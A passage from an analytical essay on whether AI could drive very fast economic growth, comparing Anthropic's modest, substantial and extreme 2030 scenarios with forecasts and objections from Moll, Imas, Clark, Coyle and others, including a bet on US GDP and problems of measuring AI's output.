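2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
3. Somebody can buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology grows explosively.

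The second assumption fails if people spend their money on work too messy to automate, on goods that need scarce physical inputs, or on what Imas calls the relational sector. In Patel's *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas defines this sector as goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, doubts that such goods will keep labour's share of income high in the long run, partly because many other goods may stay scarce too. His doubt gives little support to forecasts of fast growth, since scarce goods of any kind can hold back output.

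The third assumption comes from an old worry about who will buy the output if workers lose their wages. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who points out that workers are also the customers. The owners of AI could spend or invest the income instead, so demand would collapse only if they spent and invested too little.

Fast growth doesn't require all five assumptions, at least for a decade. The economy in the last table grows by 14% a year with no improvement in technology apart from automation, so it doesn't need explosive progress in research. The assumptions are also connected, because fast automation would encourage firms to invest and would probably speed up research too. This makes all five more likely to hold together than if they were independent, in which case an 80% chance for each would give only a one-in-three chance for all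 five.

Moll and Imas call growth of 4 to 5% a much more reasonable baseline, though they say they are not making a forecast. Moll has also bet money against very fast growth. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), his side loses if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. A rebound from a recession does not count, because growth is measured from the previous peak.

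Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Two others bet against Andrew Ho at the same odds, for a total of $240,000 against $60,000. The odds favour Moll if the chance of such growth is below 20% and MacAskill if it is above 20%. The bet is a weak test of the article's claim, because Moll would win even if growth reached 12%.

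### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, compares possible paths for the US economy up to 2030. Anthropic has an interest in how people see AI's potential, but the paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios and does not present them as predictions. In its model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ about 62% of American workers.

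| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving where AI is used | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| AI use that replaces workers rather than assisting them | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
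| GDP above its path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |
| GDP growth (% a year) | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |

Displaced workers also find it harder to change occupation in the faster scenarios. In the extreme scenario, nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed in 2030.

One can find which assumption matters most by solving the paper's equations for the substantial scenario, then replacing its values with the extreme ones, one group at a time. The results below assume that displaced workers find new jobs immediately, so they are higher than the paper's.

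| Extreme values used | GDP above its path without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Cost saving | 11% |
| Replacement of workers and number of new tasks | 12% |
| Share of work done with AI | 25% |
| All of them | 43% |

The share of work done with AI matters far more than the other assumptions. It is the product of what AI can do and how much people use it, and these two factors contribute about equally to the difference between the substantial and extreme scenarios.

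The projected gain also depends on the supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% rise in what firms pay to rent capital. In the full-employment calculation, the extreme scenario therefore requires about two-thirds more capital by 2030 than an economy without AI. If capital responded only a third as strongly, the 43% gain would shrink to about 29%. They acknowledge that 3% is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two.

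The 15.4% growth rate is for 2030, when use of AI is spreading quickly, and it need not last. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth only until most people had adopted it. In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI can spread only through cognitive work, so growth from its spread would eventually end too. They stop at 2030, largely because the model leaves out rapid advances in robotics.

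The extreme scenario would also barely settle Moll's bet. If the population grew by 0.33% a year, the paper's assumption for the labour force, GDP per person would grow by almost exactly 15%.

### Clark's appeal to science

Jack Clark of Anthropic used the extreme case in his October 2026 lecture to the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) quotes him as saying that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion now, if the technology keeps improving. This rise of nearly 50% corresponds to only 32% in the table because the economy would also grow without AI.

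Clark conceded that the number sounds outlandish and said that growth on this scale would need new industries and inventions. He expects faster change mainly because AI has begun to do science. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) thinks AI could reverse the long decline in research productivity. He cites AI's part in proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, largely AI-designed drugs in trials, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment.

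AI-driven research adds almost nothing to growth in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues calculate that it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Nearly all the extra output comes from doing existing cognitive work more cheaply. New discoveries would therefore be a reason to expect more growth than in the scenario, and slow scientific progress would not rule the scenario out.

The paper's estimate for research is probably too low, as Korinek and colleagues say, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, including the software feedback loop, except to the extent that the assumed cost savings already reflect it. But a proof or a drug candidate raises GDP only after someone turns it into a product, so Clark's examples are better evidence about growth later in the 2030s than about growth in 2030.

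### Coyle's objection about demand

The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle objects that most studies of AI cover how much it could raise productivity but not what people would want the extra output for. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), she argues that growth comes from meeting human needs, and that a transformative technology becomes so cheap that it shrinks as a share of the economy. An hour of good reading light took three hours of work to pay for in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second in the late twentieth. Electricity generation is now about 2% of British GDP, and printing 0.5%.

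GDP growth is roughly an average of growth across the economy, weighted by spending. Suppose machine-made goods start with 30% of spending and their output grows by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, spending shifts towards the slower-growing goods.

| Years | Machine-made goods' share of spending | GDP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10.4 |
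| 2.9 | 18% | 6.9 |
| 9.5 | 4% | 3.2 |

In this example, GDP growth falls by more than two-thirds in under ten years, even though the growth of machine-made output never slows. GDP would keep growing fast only if machines kept taking over new kinds of work.

Coyle's objection is therefore strong against extending a few years of rapid growth into the distant future, but weaker against the extreme scenario itself. Korinek and colleagues also use an elasticity of 0.5, so the automated share of spending already shrinks in their model as automated work gets cheaper, and growth still reaches 15.4% in 2030. However, the model leaves out the possibility that job losses reduce spending and cause further job losses.

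Coyle expects value to move towards human relationships, trust and handmade goods. This shift is compatible with a large one-time rise in income, since people could afford more of everything machines make.

### Four questions that separate the forecasts

The table compares what the forecasts imply about four differences between the two periods. The capital figures for Anthropic's scenarios come from the full-employment calculation.

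| Forecast | How much work does AI take over? | Do the remaining tasks limit output? | Does AI speed up research? | How quickly does physical capital follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, modest: 2.4% | Helps with or does 4% | Yes | Barely | 2% more capital by 2030 |
| Anthropic, substantial: 5.4% | Helps with or does 12% | Yes | Slightly | 14% more by 2030 |
| Anthropic, extreme: 15.4% | Helps with or does 30% | Yes, but automation outpaces the limit until 2030 | Slightly | About two-thirds more by 2030 |
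| Moll and Imas: 4–5% | Much less than AI's abilities would allow | Yes | Probably not explosively | Firms may not invest enough |
| Clark: $44 trillion by 2030 | As in the extreme scenario | New industries would help output grow | Yes, in many sciences | As in the extreme scenario |
| Coyle: no figure | Possibly many cognitive activities | Yes, as spending shifts to them | Possibly a lot | No estimate |
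| Erdil and Besiroglu: 30% or more | Most or all of it | Not once AI can do nearly everything | Yes | Fast enough for the AI workforce to grow with output |

Matt Clancy's 2.8% does not belong in the table because he derived it from the volatility of past growth, without making any claim about how AI works.

In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, annual growth may exceed 20% once AI has automated 30% of tasks, about the same share as in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Growth passes 30% once AI has automated roughly 50 to 70% of tasks. It also depends on how quickly the automated share is rising and how much each automated task saves.

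### Why capabilities can outrun output

In Anthropic's model, AI's abilities raise output only to the extent that people use them. The paper estimates that people use AI for 10% of the suitable work in mid-2026. If that share were still 10% in 2030, but AI had all the abilities it has in the extreme scenario, GDP would be 5 to 6% above its path without AI, instead of 43%, on the full-employment calculation.

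Weak links have a similar effect even where adoption is fast. Charles Jones, who stresses them, expects AI to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Jones also co-wrote Anthropic's scenarios, whose model reaches 15.4% under other assumptions.

Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI expect double-digit growth mainly because they extrapolate from their own surroundings. Clark says, for example, that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Few industries work under such favourable conditions. Such extrapolation may explain some high forecasts, but when a forecast comes from a worked-out model, critics still have to show which of its assumptions is wrong.

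### What GDP leaves out

GDP can also miss part of the change. If a couple use AI to write a will instead of paying a solicitor £300, recorded spending on legal services falls by £300 even if the will is just as good. Korinek and colleagues leave such household uses out of their scenarios because GDP mostly excludes them.

Business use of AI is also hard to measure. A commentary published by the IMF (2026) notes that companies often record the cost of training a model as a current expense rather than as an investment. It argues that GDP data overstate AI's immediate contribution because they count enormous capital spending, and understate its wider effect because they miss the productivity gains that spread to other businesses.

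In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell writes that statisticians could in principle correct GDP for free goods and unpaid work at home. He sees a deeper problem in using GDP to compare possible futures. Living conditions are usually better in countries with higher GDP, and they usually improve as a country's GDP grows over the decades, but he argues that a future with slower GDP growth could often be the more prosperous one. For example, a new cure that sells for $1 may add only $1 per patient to GDP, although patients would have paid thousands for it.

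If physical production doesn't explode, measurement problems are a poor explanation. Robots, factories and power stations have prices, and statisticians would hardly miss their output doubling every year. Measurement problems matter more if AI's main benefits are free advice, better health or time saved at home. Moll's bet depends on official GDP figures, so MacAskill could lose it even if AI had greatly improved people's lives in these ways.
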